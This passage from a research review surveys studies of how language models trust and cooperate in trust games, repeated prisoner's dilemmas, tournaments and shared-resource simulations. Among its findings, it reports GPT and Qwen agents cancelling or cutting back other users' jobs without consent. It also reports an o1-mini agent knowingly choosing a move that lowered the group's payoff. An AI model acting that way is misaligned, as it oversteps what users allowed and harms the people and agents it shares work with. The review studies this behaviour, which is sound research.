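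To check the connection for GPT-4.1, Yan and colleagues showed it one earlier exchange and asked it to play the banker. They then compared the amounts it returned with those the Beta-Binomial model predicts from three different priors.

| Prior used for the prediction | Typical error in the return ratio | Correlation with GPT-4.1's returns |
|---|---|---|
| All ratios equally likely | 0.161 | 0.79 |
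| Human distribution | 0.127 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4.1's elicited prior | 0.119 | 0.82 |

The elicited prior predicts best, but its error is only about 6% smaller than the human distribution's. Even the prior that treats all ratios as equally likely does well, because every prediction also uses the exchange GPT-4.1 has just seen. The test mainly shows that GPT-4.1 returns more after seeing another banker return more. It gives little evidence that the elicited prior is the model's own standard of repayment, and it covers only one of the 20 models.

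Other experiments found larger gaps between what models predict and what they do. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (Mannekote, Davies and colleagues, 2025) asked Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models to predict how much a character would send to a banker who always returned $1, $3 or $5, and then had them play that character. In most cases, the predictions became less accurate the further ahead the models tried to predict, up to six rounds.

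Models' statements of trust are no better a guide to their behaviour. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tried to build trust between two copies of GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 or DeepSeek-V3, for instance through friendly conversation. They then measured it with a psychological questionnaire, investment games and attempts at persuasion. Questionnaire scores were either weakly or strongly negatively correlated with the trust that models showed in their behaviour.

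Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, changed a model's expectations by training copies of Qwen3-32B on invented documents that described AI users as either mostly helping others or mostly exploiting them. With no information about the other player's past, the copies trained on exploitative users expected smaller returns and sent less money to people, which suggests that expectations affect trust. But expectations don't fully determine trust. When the other player was an AI user with a record of ten generous exchanges, both kinds of copy expected about $15 back from sending $10, yet the copies trained on helpful users sent $8.6 and the others only $3.7.

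The copies trained on exploitative users were reluctant to trust people specifically. Given a record of ten exploitative exchanges, they sent 8 cents to a person but $7.19 when a random device with the same record decided the return.

### Whom models trust

Descriptions of the other player also change a model's predictions. Yan and colleagues repeated their loop with GPT-4.1, replacing the anonymous investor with a doctor, an AI or one of several public figures. The predicted return ratio ranged from 0.298 to 0.447 depending on the investor, which corresponds to anything from a loss of about 11% of the amount sent to a gain of 34%.

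To explain the differences, Yan and colleagues described four investors who were high or low in warmth (good intentions) and competence (ability). They fitted this formula, in which W and C are 1 for high and 0 for low:

r = 0.184 + 0.161W + 0.017C + 0.086(W × C)

GPT-4.1 expected an investor with neither quality to get back 18% of the tripled money. Competence alone raised this to 20%, warmth alone to 35%, and both together to 45%, so it expected only warm investors to break even. The formula accounted for 81% of the variation in its predictions for the doctor, the public figures and the other investors. GPT-4.1 supplied the warmth and competence ratings as well as the predictions, so the close fit shows that its stereotypes are consistent, but not whether they are accurate. People also associate trustworthiness more with warmth than with competence, according to *Warmth Centrality in Social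 Cognitive Networks of Fairness Reputation Across Players*.

Warmth matters less when a model decides on a loan. *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans* (Lerman and Dover, 2025) compared five models, including GPT-5 and o3-mini, with people in scenarios such as lending to a business owner and hiring a babysitter. The size of GPT-5's loans correlated at 0.61 with the applicant's competence but only 0.13 with their benevolence. For people, the correlation with competence was 0.18. The models followed the descriptions much more closely than people did.

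The models also reacted more to demographic details than the human participants did. Most of the models recommended lending about $5,000 more to men than to women, and between $2,000 and $14,000 more to Jewish applicants than to Christian ones. The human participants showed weaker and less consistent differences. In Xie and colleagues' trust game, however, GPT-4 sent women about 76 cents more than men, so a bias measured in one task may reverse in another.

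When a model plays a particular kind of person, the amount of detail in the description affects how realistic its biases are. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) simulated American voters using models that had not yet been trained as assistants. In one trust game with human players, Democrats sent 2.11 more to members of their own party than to opponents, and Republicans sent 1.76 more. When Mixtral 8x22B was given short biographies, the gaps were 2.21 for Democrats and 0.53 for Republicans. With long, interview-style life stories, they were 2.15 and 1.31.

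## Reciprocity: how models play repeated dilemmas

A player who meets the same partner repeatedly can judge that partner by their record instead of a description. Cooperation can then benefit even a selfish player, because helping a partner now may bring help later and cheating may bring retaliation. Game theorists call this direct reciprocity. Whether it keeps two players cooperating depends largely on how each responds to a betrayal.

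### Strategies that remember one round

Five probabilities fully describe a strategy that depends only on the previous round: the chance of cooperating in the first round, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the table below, a player "exploits" a partner by defecting while the partner cooperates. The last column shows the earnings of a partner who defects in every round, with the usual payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

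| Strategy | First round | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting | After both defected | A constant defector earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5, 1, 1, 1 … |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | small | 1 | small | mostly 1, sometimes 5 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5, 1, 1, 1 … |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5, 1, 5, 1 … |
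| Forgiver | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5, 1, 5, 1 … |

Tit-for-tat copies the partner's last move, and its generous version sometimes cooperates even after the partner defects. Grim trigger cooperates until either player defects, then defects in every later round. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move if that earned 5 or 3 and switches if it earned 1 or 0. Forgiver defects only in the round after its partner has exploited it.

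The strategies also recover differently when one of two identical players defects by accident. Two grim-trigger players then defect forever. Two tit-for-tat players, or two Forgivers, take turns exploiting each other and average 2.5 points a round instead of 3. Two win-stay, lose-shift players both defect once and then go back to cooperating.

### Five models' strategies

Most experiments pair a model with an opponent, so they record its choices only in the situations that come up during play. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, instead asked each model what it would do in all five situations. They called the two options L and R, listed the payoffs and told the model that the final reward was the total number of points. They then described a situation, such as a previous round in which the model chose L and the other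 agent chose R, and asked for a single letter with no explanation. Each model answered 50 times per situation, and the table shows how many answers were cooperative.

| Model | First round | After both cooperated | After being exploited | After exploiting | After both defected | Closest strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | win-stay, lose-shift |
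| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | between Forgiver and win-stay, lose-shift |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | generous tit-for-tat |

All five models continue to cooperate with a cooperative partner, and four of them always retaliate when exploited. They differ more in what they do after exploiting someone else. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama go back to cooperating, GPT-4o and Gemini continue to defect, and GPT-5 is split almost evenly.

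With these five numbers, Pal and colleagues could calculate how each strategy would do against any opponent, including ones that no model has played. But the numbers are less precise than they look. The team used settings that make answers nearly deterministic, so a model may give the same answer 50 times even if it only slightly favours that answer.

### How a defector can beat Forgiver

A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. If it also always cooperates with that copy, Pal and colleagues call it a partner strategy. In a game that never ends, all five models use partner strategies. If the game has a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's strategies are still equilibria.

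Forgiver shows how such a small change can matter. Against a constant defector, it cooperates in the first round, and the defector gets 5. It then retaliates, and both get 1. Because it cooperates after mutual defection, the pattern repeats. In an endless game, the defector averages 3 per round, the same as under mutual cooperation, so it gains nothing by defecting.

When the game can stop, early rounds count for more than later ones, and the defector gets the 5 first. If d is the chance of another round, the defector's average payoff per round is

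(5 + d) / (1 + d)

With d at 0.99, this comes to about 3.01, which is more than 3, so Forgiver is no longer an equilibrium strategy. GPT-5's strategy has the same weakness, because it also always defects after being exploited and always cooperates after mutual defection. Llama's strategy doesn't have this weakness, because it cooperates only about half the time after mutual defection, and a constant defector therefore averages around 2.7 in the long run.

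The gain from exploiting Forgiver is tiny in a long game. A game with a 1% chance of stopping after each round lasts 100 rounds on average, and the defector earns about 301 points instead of 300. Failing the equilibrium test is therefore weak evidence of how Claude Sonnet 4 would do in practice in long games. The problem is serious in short games. With a 50% chance of stopping, the defector averages 3.67 points per round, 22% more than the 3 a cooperator would earn.

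The weakness also depends on how much of the history the model sees. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude Sonnet 4 answered a constant defector with one cooperative move followed by two defections. The defector then earns 5, 1, 1, an average of 2.33, and would do better by cooperating. Llama changed in the opposite direction. It cooperated after being exploited in 13 of 50 answers when it saw only one round, and in 38 when it could also see that mutual cooperation had come before the exploitation. A strategy measured with one round of history therefore may not describe how a model plays when it can see the whole game, as deployed models usually can.

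### Shorter games and stronger temptation

Cooperation should become less attractive as the game becomes more likely to end. With the usual payoffs, even grim trigger can't keep two selfish players cooperating if the chance of stopping after each round is above 50%. Pal and colleagues added a line to the prompt that gave this chance as 1%, 10%, 20% or 50%.

Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver at all four values. Llama switched from generous tit-for-tat to grim trigger as soon as the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, then stayed very close to it whether the figure was 1% or 50%. GPT-5 did adjust. After exploiting its partner, it cooperated in 43 of 50 answers at 1% but only 9 at 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from almost always cooperating in the first round to doing so less than half the time. (Two of the paper's tables give different counts for Gemini and GPT-4o, but both show this fall.)

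The two models that adjusted in the expected direction did not play equilibrium strategies at any of these stopping probabilities, while Llama did at all of them. Llama could do this without adjusting, because grim trigger is an equilibrium at every stopping probability up to 50%. A model can therefore pass either the equilibrium test or the test of sensible adjustment without passing the other.

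The researchers also varied the temptation to defect. Players got 10 each for mutual cooperation and x each for mutual defection. If only one defected, the defector got 10 + x and the other got nothing. Defecting therefore gained a player x whatever the other did. Gemini's first-round cooperation fell from 50 answers out of 50 when x was 0 to 5 when x was 9, and GPT-5 also became less likely to restore cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4 played Forgiver for every x below 10. A constant defector would average 5 + x against Forgiver, which is more than the 10 from mutual cooperation when x is above 5, and comes to 14 when x is 9.

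Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 did best when Pal and colleagues played the models' strategies against each other. It won 12 of 15 tournaments when strategies also played copies of themselves, and 11 of 15 when they didn't. The other strategies nearly always cooperated with a cooperative partner, so few opponents could exploit Forgiver's weakness. Another strategy could win in a population with more defectors.

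### Adding one sentence to the prompt

One added sentence changed the models' strategies more than any change in the payoffs did. Pal and colleagues tried nine such sentences, and the table shows the named strategy closest to each model's answers.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try to get more points than the other agent. | always defect | always defect | always defect | always defect | grim trigger |
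| Exploit the other agent as much as possible. | always defect | always defect | always defect | always defect | always defect |
| Maximize your own number of points. | always defect | always defect | always defect | win-stay, lose-shift | grim trigger |
| Think about winning. | always defect | always defect | always defect | grim trigger | grim trigger |
| Play like a pro. | win-stay, lose-shift | grim trigger | grim trigger | win-stay, lose-shift | grim trigger |
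| Accumulate many points, but do not exploit. | always cooperate | Forgiver | always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| Maximize your points, keep in mind the other's welfare. | Forgiver | always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| Think about fair outcomes. | Forgiver | always cooperate | Forgiver | Forgiver | Forgiver |
| Be a saint. | always cooperate | always cooperate | always cooperate | always cooperate | Forgiver |

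When the sentence "Maximize your own number of points" was added to the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o went from cooperating in all 50 first rounds to cooperating in none. The sentence adds almost no information, because the original prompt already stated that the reward was the total number of points. Switching to defection also doesn't serve the stated goal. In a long game against any of the five original strategies, constant defection earns at most 3 points per round on average, and against GPT-4o's grim trigger it earns close to 1. These two models seem to treat a mention of self-interest as a cue to defect, without working out which strategy earns the most. GPT-5 and Llama continued to open with cooperation.

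### Cooperation across 25 models

All five of these models begin by cooperating, but not all models do. Affonso tested 25 models on 38 games and found cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models played more alike in other kinds of game, coordinating successfully 62% to 85% of the time and scoring from 0.28 to 0.38 for competitiveness. Their scores for strategic depth, meaning how many steps ahead a model reasons, varied more, from 0.54 to 0.90.

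The cooperation rates pool ten games (four versions of the prisoner's dilemma and six others, including three public goods games), so they can't be compared directly with the human figure for any one game. Affonso also calculated how often each model cooperated right after its partner cooperated and right after its partner defected. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Opponents | Cooperation rate | After partner cooperated | After partner defected |
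|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | fixed programs | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | fixed programs | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | fixed programs | 53.7% | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | fixed programs | 48.4% | 64.8% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | programs and models | 56.8% | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| GPT-4o Mini | programs and models | 50.3% | 67.2% | 18.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | programs and models | 39.8% | 68.5% | 5.1% |
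| Llama 3.3 70B | programs and models | 19.9% | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | programs and models | 6.3% | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | programs and models | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Most models in the study reciprocate, while GPT-5 Nano defects whatever its partner does. Affonso calls the Gemini 3 models grudge-holders because they almost never cooperate after a defection. But tit-for-tat never cooperates after a defection either, and it forgives as soon as its partner cooperates again. Identifying a grudge would require looking at rounds in which a partner has gone back to cooperating, and the table doesn't separate those out.

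Scores on a trust index, based on three trust games, ranged from 0.03 for GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Claude Opus 4.5. Affonso sees the same pattern in trust as in cooperation, but Llama 3.3 70B is a clear exception. It cooperated only 20% of the time but scored 0.59 on trust, higher than the average for every company with more than one model in the study.

Small and large models are harder to compare because they faced different opponents. The frontier models played only fixed programs, once each per game. The other models, most of them smaller, also played one another, and several of them rarely cooperate. In the rounds that the reply figures cover, partners of Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated about 72% of the time, and partners of Claude Haiku 4.5 about 50%.

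If Haiku had met Opus's mix of partner moves and replied at its own measured rates, it would have cooperated about 51% of the time (0.72 × 68.5% + 0.28 × 5.1%), compared with 37% for its actual mix. The same calculation gives 68% for Opus, so the gap between them shrinks from 31 points to 17. This rough adjustment probably goes too far, since a cooperative model draws more cooperation from partners who reciprocate. Still, the 30-point difference that Affonso reports between Anthropic's budget and frontier models partly reflects whom they played. GPT-5 Nano's rate would stay near 2% with any partners.

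### The last round

When players know which round is last, backward induction predicts that they will defect in every round, but people still cooperate in the last round 10 to 20% of the time.

Pal and colleagues had their five models play each other, and copies of themselves, for ten rounds. When told that the game would last at least ten rounds, every model cooperated throughout. When told that it would last exactly ten, GPT-5 cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, while the other four never defected.

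When the same researchers presented the dilemma as a single round with no further interaction, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o defected in all 50 answers. Yet both models cooperated in the last of ten rounds, which has the same payoffs and also has no round after it. A general concern for the other player's payoff can't explain this cooperation, because it would apply to the single round too. The models may be repaying nine rounds of cooperation or simply continuing a pattern.

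*Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (De Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that older models continue the pattern of earlier rounds. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o played a "harmony game", in which cooperating earns more whatever the partner does, but they cooperated only about 60% of the time. In one case, GPT-4o explained that defecting was safer because both players had just defected. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated in every round of the same game.

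In Affonso's data, last-round behaviour splits the models differently:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Claude Opus 4.6 plays the last round as it plays the one before. Affonso suggests that cooperation may be a goal in itself for such models, but acknowledges that they may simply not apply backward induction. The pattern doesn't hold for all of Anthropic's frontier models, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation drops by almost 29 points in the last round.

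### Why the two studies disagree

Pal and colleagues found that GPT-5 cooperated until the last round and was the only model to defect then. In Affonso's study, several Google and OpenAI models defected in the last round, and the GPT-5 models defected from the beginning.

The most likely explanation for the differing GPT-5 results is that the two studies tested different models from the same family. Pal and colleagues ran the full GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, while Affonso ran the much smaller GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano. Nano cooperated in only 2.4% of first rounds, before any partner had moved, so hostile partners can't explain its behaviour. Larger and later members of the family cooperate far more. GPT-5.4 reached 48% in Affonso's study, and GPT-5.2 cooperated 54% of the time in de Melo and colleagues' experiment. Very low cooperation therefore seems specific to the small models.

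The last-round results have more possible explanations. The frontier models in Affonso's study are mostly newer than the models Pal and colleagues tested. Affonso's models could also write out their reasoning before choosing, while Pal and colleagues allowed only a letter, which left GPT-4o no room to work out that no eleventh round would follow. But Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons internally before it answers and still cooperated in the tenth round, so room to reason isn't enough by itself to make a model defect. The partners also differed, since Pal and colleagues' models had seen only cooperation by round ten, whereas Affonso's figures average over friendly and hostile programs.

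Only Llama 3.3 70B appears in both studies, and its results are the hardest to reconcile. It cooperated in all 50 answers after mutual cooperation in Pal and colleagues' study, but in only 14% of rounds after a partner's cooperation in Affonso's. The labels may be partly responsible. In Pal and colleagues' prompts, L always means cooperate and always comes first, so a tendency to pick the first option would look like cooperation. Llama chose L in all 50 answers to the one-round game, and in 47 of 50 answers after being exploited at x = 10, where mutual cooperation pays no more than mutual defection. A bias towards L can't fully explain its answers, because Llama chose R every time when told to exploit its partner after mutual cooperation. In Affonso's study, the letter that stands for cooperation can change from one round to the next, so a model that loses track of the letters could look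 erratic.

### Newer models with generous partners

In De Melo and colleagues' main experiment, each of the three newer models played 180 games of 20 rounds with scripted partners. A generous partner always rewarded cooperation and often overlooked defection. An extortionate partner cooperated just enough to keep the model cooperating while earning more than the model. The prompt also gave the partner a reputation, and after each round the model saw a picture of the partner's face.

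Overall cooperation was similar, at 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54% for GPT-5.2 and 52% for Gemini 3. The partner's behaviour mattered most. The models cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners who had a good reputation (62%) than a bad one (42%). Facial expressions had no clear overall effect on these models, though they had affected the older ones.

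People were much less uniform in an earlier human experiment with the same design. The partner's strategy accounted for 18% of the variation in people's cooperation that the other factors left unexplained, compared with 72% for GPT-4o and 96% for Claude 3.5. Part of the difference arises because repeated runs of one model vary less than a group of people.

The models behaved differently in the last round with a generous partner. Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini 3 always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the partner had a bad reputation, it cooperated more often when the partner's expressions had been friendly. Gemini 3 Pro never cooperated in the last round in Affonso's study, but this is therefore not a fixed trait of the Gemini 3 family, since information about the partner was enough to change it. De Melo and colleagues warn that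 a counterpart who knows which model it faces could time its own defection to the model's habits.

### Change from one generation to the next

Affonso found that cooperation fell across generations of OpenAI models and rose across generations of Google models. The headline fall, from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, compares models from different size tiers, but the change is still large within one tier. Cooperation among OpenAI's Mini models fell from 50.3% (GPT-4o Mini) to 38.5% (GPT-4.1 Mini) and then 6.3% (GPT-5 Mini). Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% (Gemini 2.0) to 28.5% (Gemini 2.5) and then 56.8% (Gemini 3). All six were tested against the same range of opponents, so these are the study's most reliable comparisons across generations.

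The larger models don't follow either trend. GPT-4.1 cooperated 54% of the time, GPT-5.3 23% and GPT-5.4 48%. Cooperation fell from 56% for Gemini 3 Pro to 36% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company that replaces a model with its successor can't tell from the direction of earlier changes how cooperation will change.

Affonso also describes the developer as the main predictor of how cooperative a model is. That fits Anthropic's models better than the rest. Cooperation rates range from 1.5% to 54% for OpenAI's models and from 8% to 57% for Google's, so knowing which of these two companies made a model barely helps predict its rate.

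### Evolutionary tournaments

A strategy that earns well against one set of opponents may fail as the population changes. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, studied this with populations of 24 players, two copies each of ten classic strategies and two language models. Everyone played everyone else, and the researchers then multiplied the number of copies of each strategy by the square of the ratio of its average score to the mean. A strategy that scored 20% above the mean grew by 44%, so two copies became three after rounding. Each tournament ran this cycle four times.

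The main comparison was between GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash at three stopping probabilities:

| Chance of stopping after each round | GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate | Gemini 2.5 Flash's cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 85% |
| 25% | 87% | 77% |
| 75% | 96% | 2% |

When each round has a 75% chance of being the last, the chance of another round is only 25%, well below the 50% that selfish players need to sustain cooperation. Gemini defected almost every time and grew from 2 copies to 16, while GPT-4o Mini died out by the third phase. The only other survivor was a version of tit-for-tat that begins by defecting. Gemini's strategy won the tournament but eliminated the partners it had profited from, so the remaining players would earn about 1 point a round from one another, a third of what cooperators earn.

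In another tournament, GPT-4o Mini and Gemini met Claude 3 Haiku. After being exploited, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, GPT-4o Mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Payne and Alloui-Cros read such differences as strategic "fingerprints" of the three companies. But they ran each tournament only once, with small models that are now old, and most populations changed by just a few copies. Gemini's takeover at a 75% stopping probability is more convincing, because it is large and matches the theory. It also fits Pal and colleagues' finding that Gemini 2.5 Pro became less cooperative as the stopping probability rose.

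Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, tested four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model wrote complete strategies that it was told to make aggressive, cooperative or neutral, under three styles of prompt. The models also turned these strategies into programs. Populations of 12 agents, four of each type, then evolved until only one type was left. Cooperative agents won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt style, and neutral agents won most often in the other two.

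Zúñiga Bolívar takes this as evidence that the models have a cooperative bias. But the set-up favours that result. Most of the neutral strategies cooperated almost as much as the cooperative ones, so about two thirds of each population was cooperative at the start. When eight of the 12 agents were aggressive and each move had a 10% chance of flipping by mistake, aggressive agents took over in 52% to 77% of runs, close to their starting share of 67%. Because the models wrote every strategy as instructed, the experiment shows how well their aggressive and cooperative programs perform, but not which kind a model would choose without instructions.

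## Cooperation in groups

Tit-for-tat works between two players because the punishment falls only on the player who defected. In groups, punishment can rarely be targeted this way. In the four-player public goods game, each unit contributed returns 0.4 to every player. If one player keeps everything and another responds by withholding 10 units, the free-rider loses 4 units, but so does each of the two remaining contributors. If they retaliate too, cooperation collapses, even though only one player initially defected.

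The threat of retaliation also weakens as the group grows. With 16 players and the same multiplier of 1.6, each unit contributed returns 0.1 to each player. A free-rider gains 9 per round by keeping 10 units and loses only 1 when another player stops contributing, so retaliation has little effect unless many players join in.

A group of models may cooperate because the models give weight to one another's payoffs, or because the rules make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. Researchers can measure the effect of the rules by varying them while keeping the same models. If they instead compare different models under the same rules, any difference in cooperation may reflect disposition, ability, or both.

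### A shared fishery

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five agents, all copies of the same model, share a lake with 100 tons of fish. Each month, every agent privately chooses how much to catch. The agents then see one another's catches and can talk. If less than 5 tons of fish are left, the stock collapses. Otherwise, it doubles, up to a maximum of 100 tons.

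The group can safely take 50 tons a month, or 10 each. An agent that takes 20 gains an extra 10 tons immediately, but the lake then recovers to only 80 tons, and all five agents share that loss. Each agent gets 120 tons over 12 months if they all keep to 10 a month, but only 20 if they empty the lake in the first month.

Each model had 15 runs, split between the lake and two similar settings, a pasture and a river. GPT-4o kept the resource from running out for the full 12 months in eight runs, Claude 3 Opus in seven and GPT-4-turbo in six. Most of the other models exhausted it within about a month. A later replication, *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the results.

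Poor foresight explains these collapses better than greed. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a catch without a group to bargain with, even the best model chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. Models that did better on this test also kept the resource going longer. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took more than a stated threshold added four months to the average survival time. Because the reminder included the threshold, it may have helped agents more with calculating a sustainable catch than with considering the ethics of their choice. GovSim therefore can't distinguish a model that doesn't care about the group from one that can't predict the effect of its catch.

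### One agent for everyone or one each

Agents that work for different people may also have to share a resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared a single agent serving every user with teams in which each user had their own agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each. The table shows results for two Claude models when the agents in a team could message one another.

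| Shared resource | Measure of success | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | share of the best achievable value | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release queue | share of the best achievable value | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

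In the fourth setting, agents placed group food orders or booked trips, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent fulfilled that request about twice as often as the teams did.

Little of this looks like selfishness. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16. An agent that never acts isn't free-riding in the usual sense, because it does nothing for its own user either. In the group bookings, someone had almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often paid before receiving the message. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 episodes and blocked payment until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 46% in a plain rerun.

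GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with this apparently hostile behaviour usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario, so a group's score is a poor measure of how considerate its members are.

The single agent also started with more information, since it received every user's request, while each team member received only its own user's at the start. The comparison shows that dividing the work this way causes losses, but it does not show that the agents put their own users first.

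*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates coordination more cleanly. Groups of nine agents could complete up to eight jobs, but only if they spread their requests well. All nine agents saw the same number in their prompts in one condition, while each saw a different number in another. The two conditions used the same set of prompts overall and differed only in which agents were grouped together.

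Groups of OpenAI's Sol completed an average of 7.25 jobs when the agents had different numbers, compared with 5.12 when they shared a number. Gemini's average rose from 5.50 to 7.25. Claude Haiku made the same choice in every condition, so the numbers didn't help it. The prompts were identical, so a change in disposition can't explain the gains. Identical agents that see the same thing tend to choose the same thing, and the different numbers let them choose differently.

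### Altruism in a simulated city

Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, kept the rules fixed and compared models. They placed 225 copies of a model in a city of nine blocks, each with room for 50 residents, and let them move. A resident's payoff depends on the share ρ of the block that is occupied:

- 2ρ if the block is at most half full
- 1.5 − ρ if it is more than half full

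The payoff peaks at 1 when a block is half full, so the best outcome for the city is 25 residents in every block. But a slightly crowded block gives a higher payoff than a slightly empty one. Suppose one block has 20 residents, who get 0.80 each, and another has 30, who get 0.90 each. A resident who moves from the emptier block to the fuller one gets 0.88, a gain of 0.08. The move lowers the payoff of everyone else in both blocks, so the city's total payoff falls by 1.28.

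The table shows how close each city came to the best possible total and the share of decisions to move that were altruistic, meaning they raised the city's total without benefiting the agent that moved. In some runs, agents could post and like messages on a public board.

| Model | Share of best total, no board | Altruistic moves, no board | Share of best total, with board | Altruistic moves, with board |
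|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 86% | 0% | 86% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 86% | 0.3% | 93% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 0% | 94% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 100% | 31% | 100% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 52% | 100% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 54% | 100% | 64% |

The city's total started at 210.4 out of a possible 225, or 94%, according to one o1-mini agent's log. The o1-mini agents therefore ended up worse off than if nobody had moved. The agent with this log worked out that its move would lower the total and chose it anyway, citing its "personal satisfaction", so this wasn't simply a mistake. A DeepSeek-R1 agent accepted a drop in its own payoff from 0.98 to 0.96 because the move would add 1.4 to the total.

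Li and colleagues conclude that some models are inherently altruistic. Their evidence that models differ is fairly good, but "inherently" is too strong. Every prompt included the formula for the city's total reward, and the main version asked agents to consider it. The split between models remained when the researchers dropped that request but kept the formula. The experiment therefore shows how much weight models give to a group goal that someone has pointed out to them, but not whether they would look for one themselves.

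### Rules that make cooperation pay

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach in *CoopEval*, a benchmark presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning. They told every model to maximise its own points and then changed the rules of the games. They tested six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The models played a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which two sellers each gain by undercutting the other. Without extra rules, nearly all the models defected, though GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games.

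Under repetition, the same players meet again with 80% probability after each round, so a player who defects now can lose cooperation later. Under reputation, partners change every round but can see a player's record, so strangers have to punish a defector. A fuller version also shows how a player's past partners had behaved, which helps to distinguish retaliation from unprovoked defection.

Mediation lets players hand their decision to a third party whose plan is public. A good mediator cooperates on everyone's behalf if all players delegate, and otherwise defects on behalf of those who did. In this prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. If the other player delegates, a player gets 2 by delegating and 1 by defecting, because the mediator then defects too. If the other player doesn't delegate,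 delegating and defecting give the same result. A selfish player therefore never does worse by delegating than by defecting.

A contract changes the payoffs directly. For example, both players might accept a contract that lets any player who cooperates collect 2 points from the other. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out.

| Your choice | Your payoff if the other cooperates | Your payoff if the other defects |
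|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | 2 | 0 |
| Defect, no contract | 3 | 1 |
| Cooperate, with contract | 2 | 2 |
| Defect, with contract | 1 | 1 |

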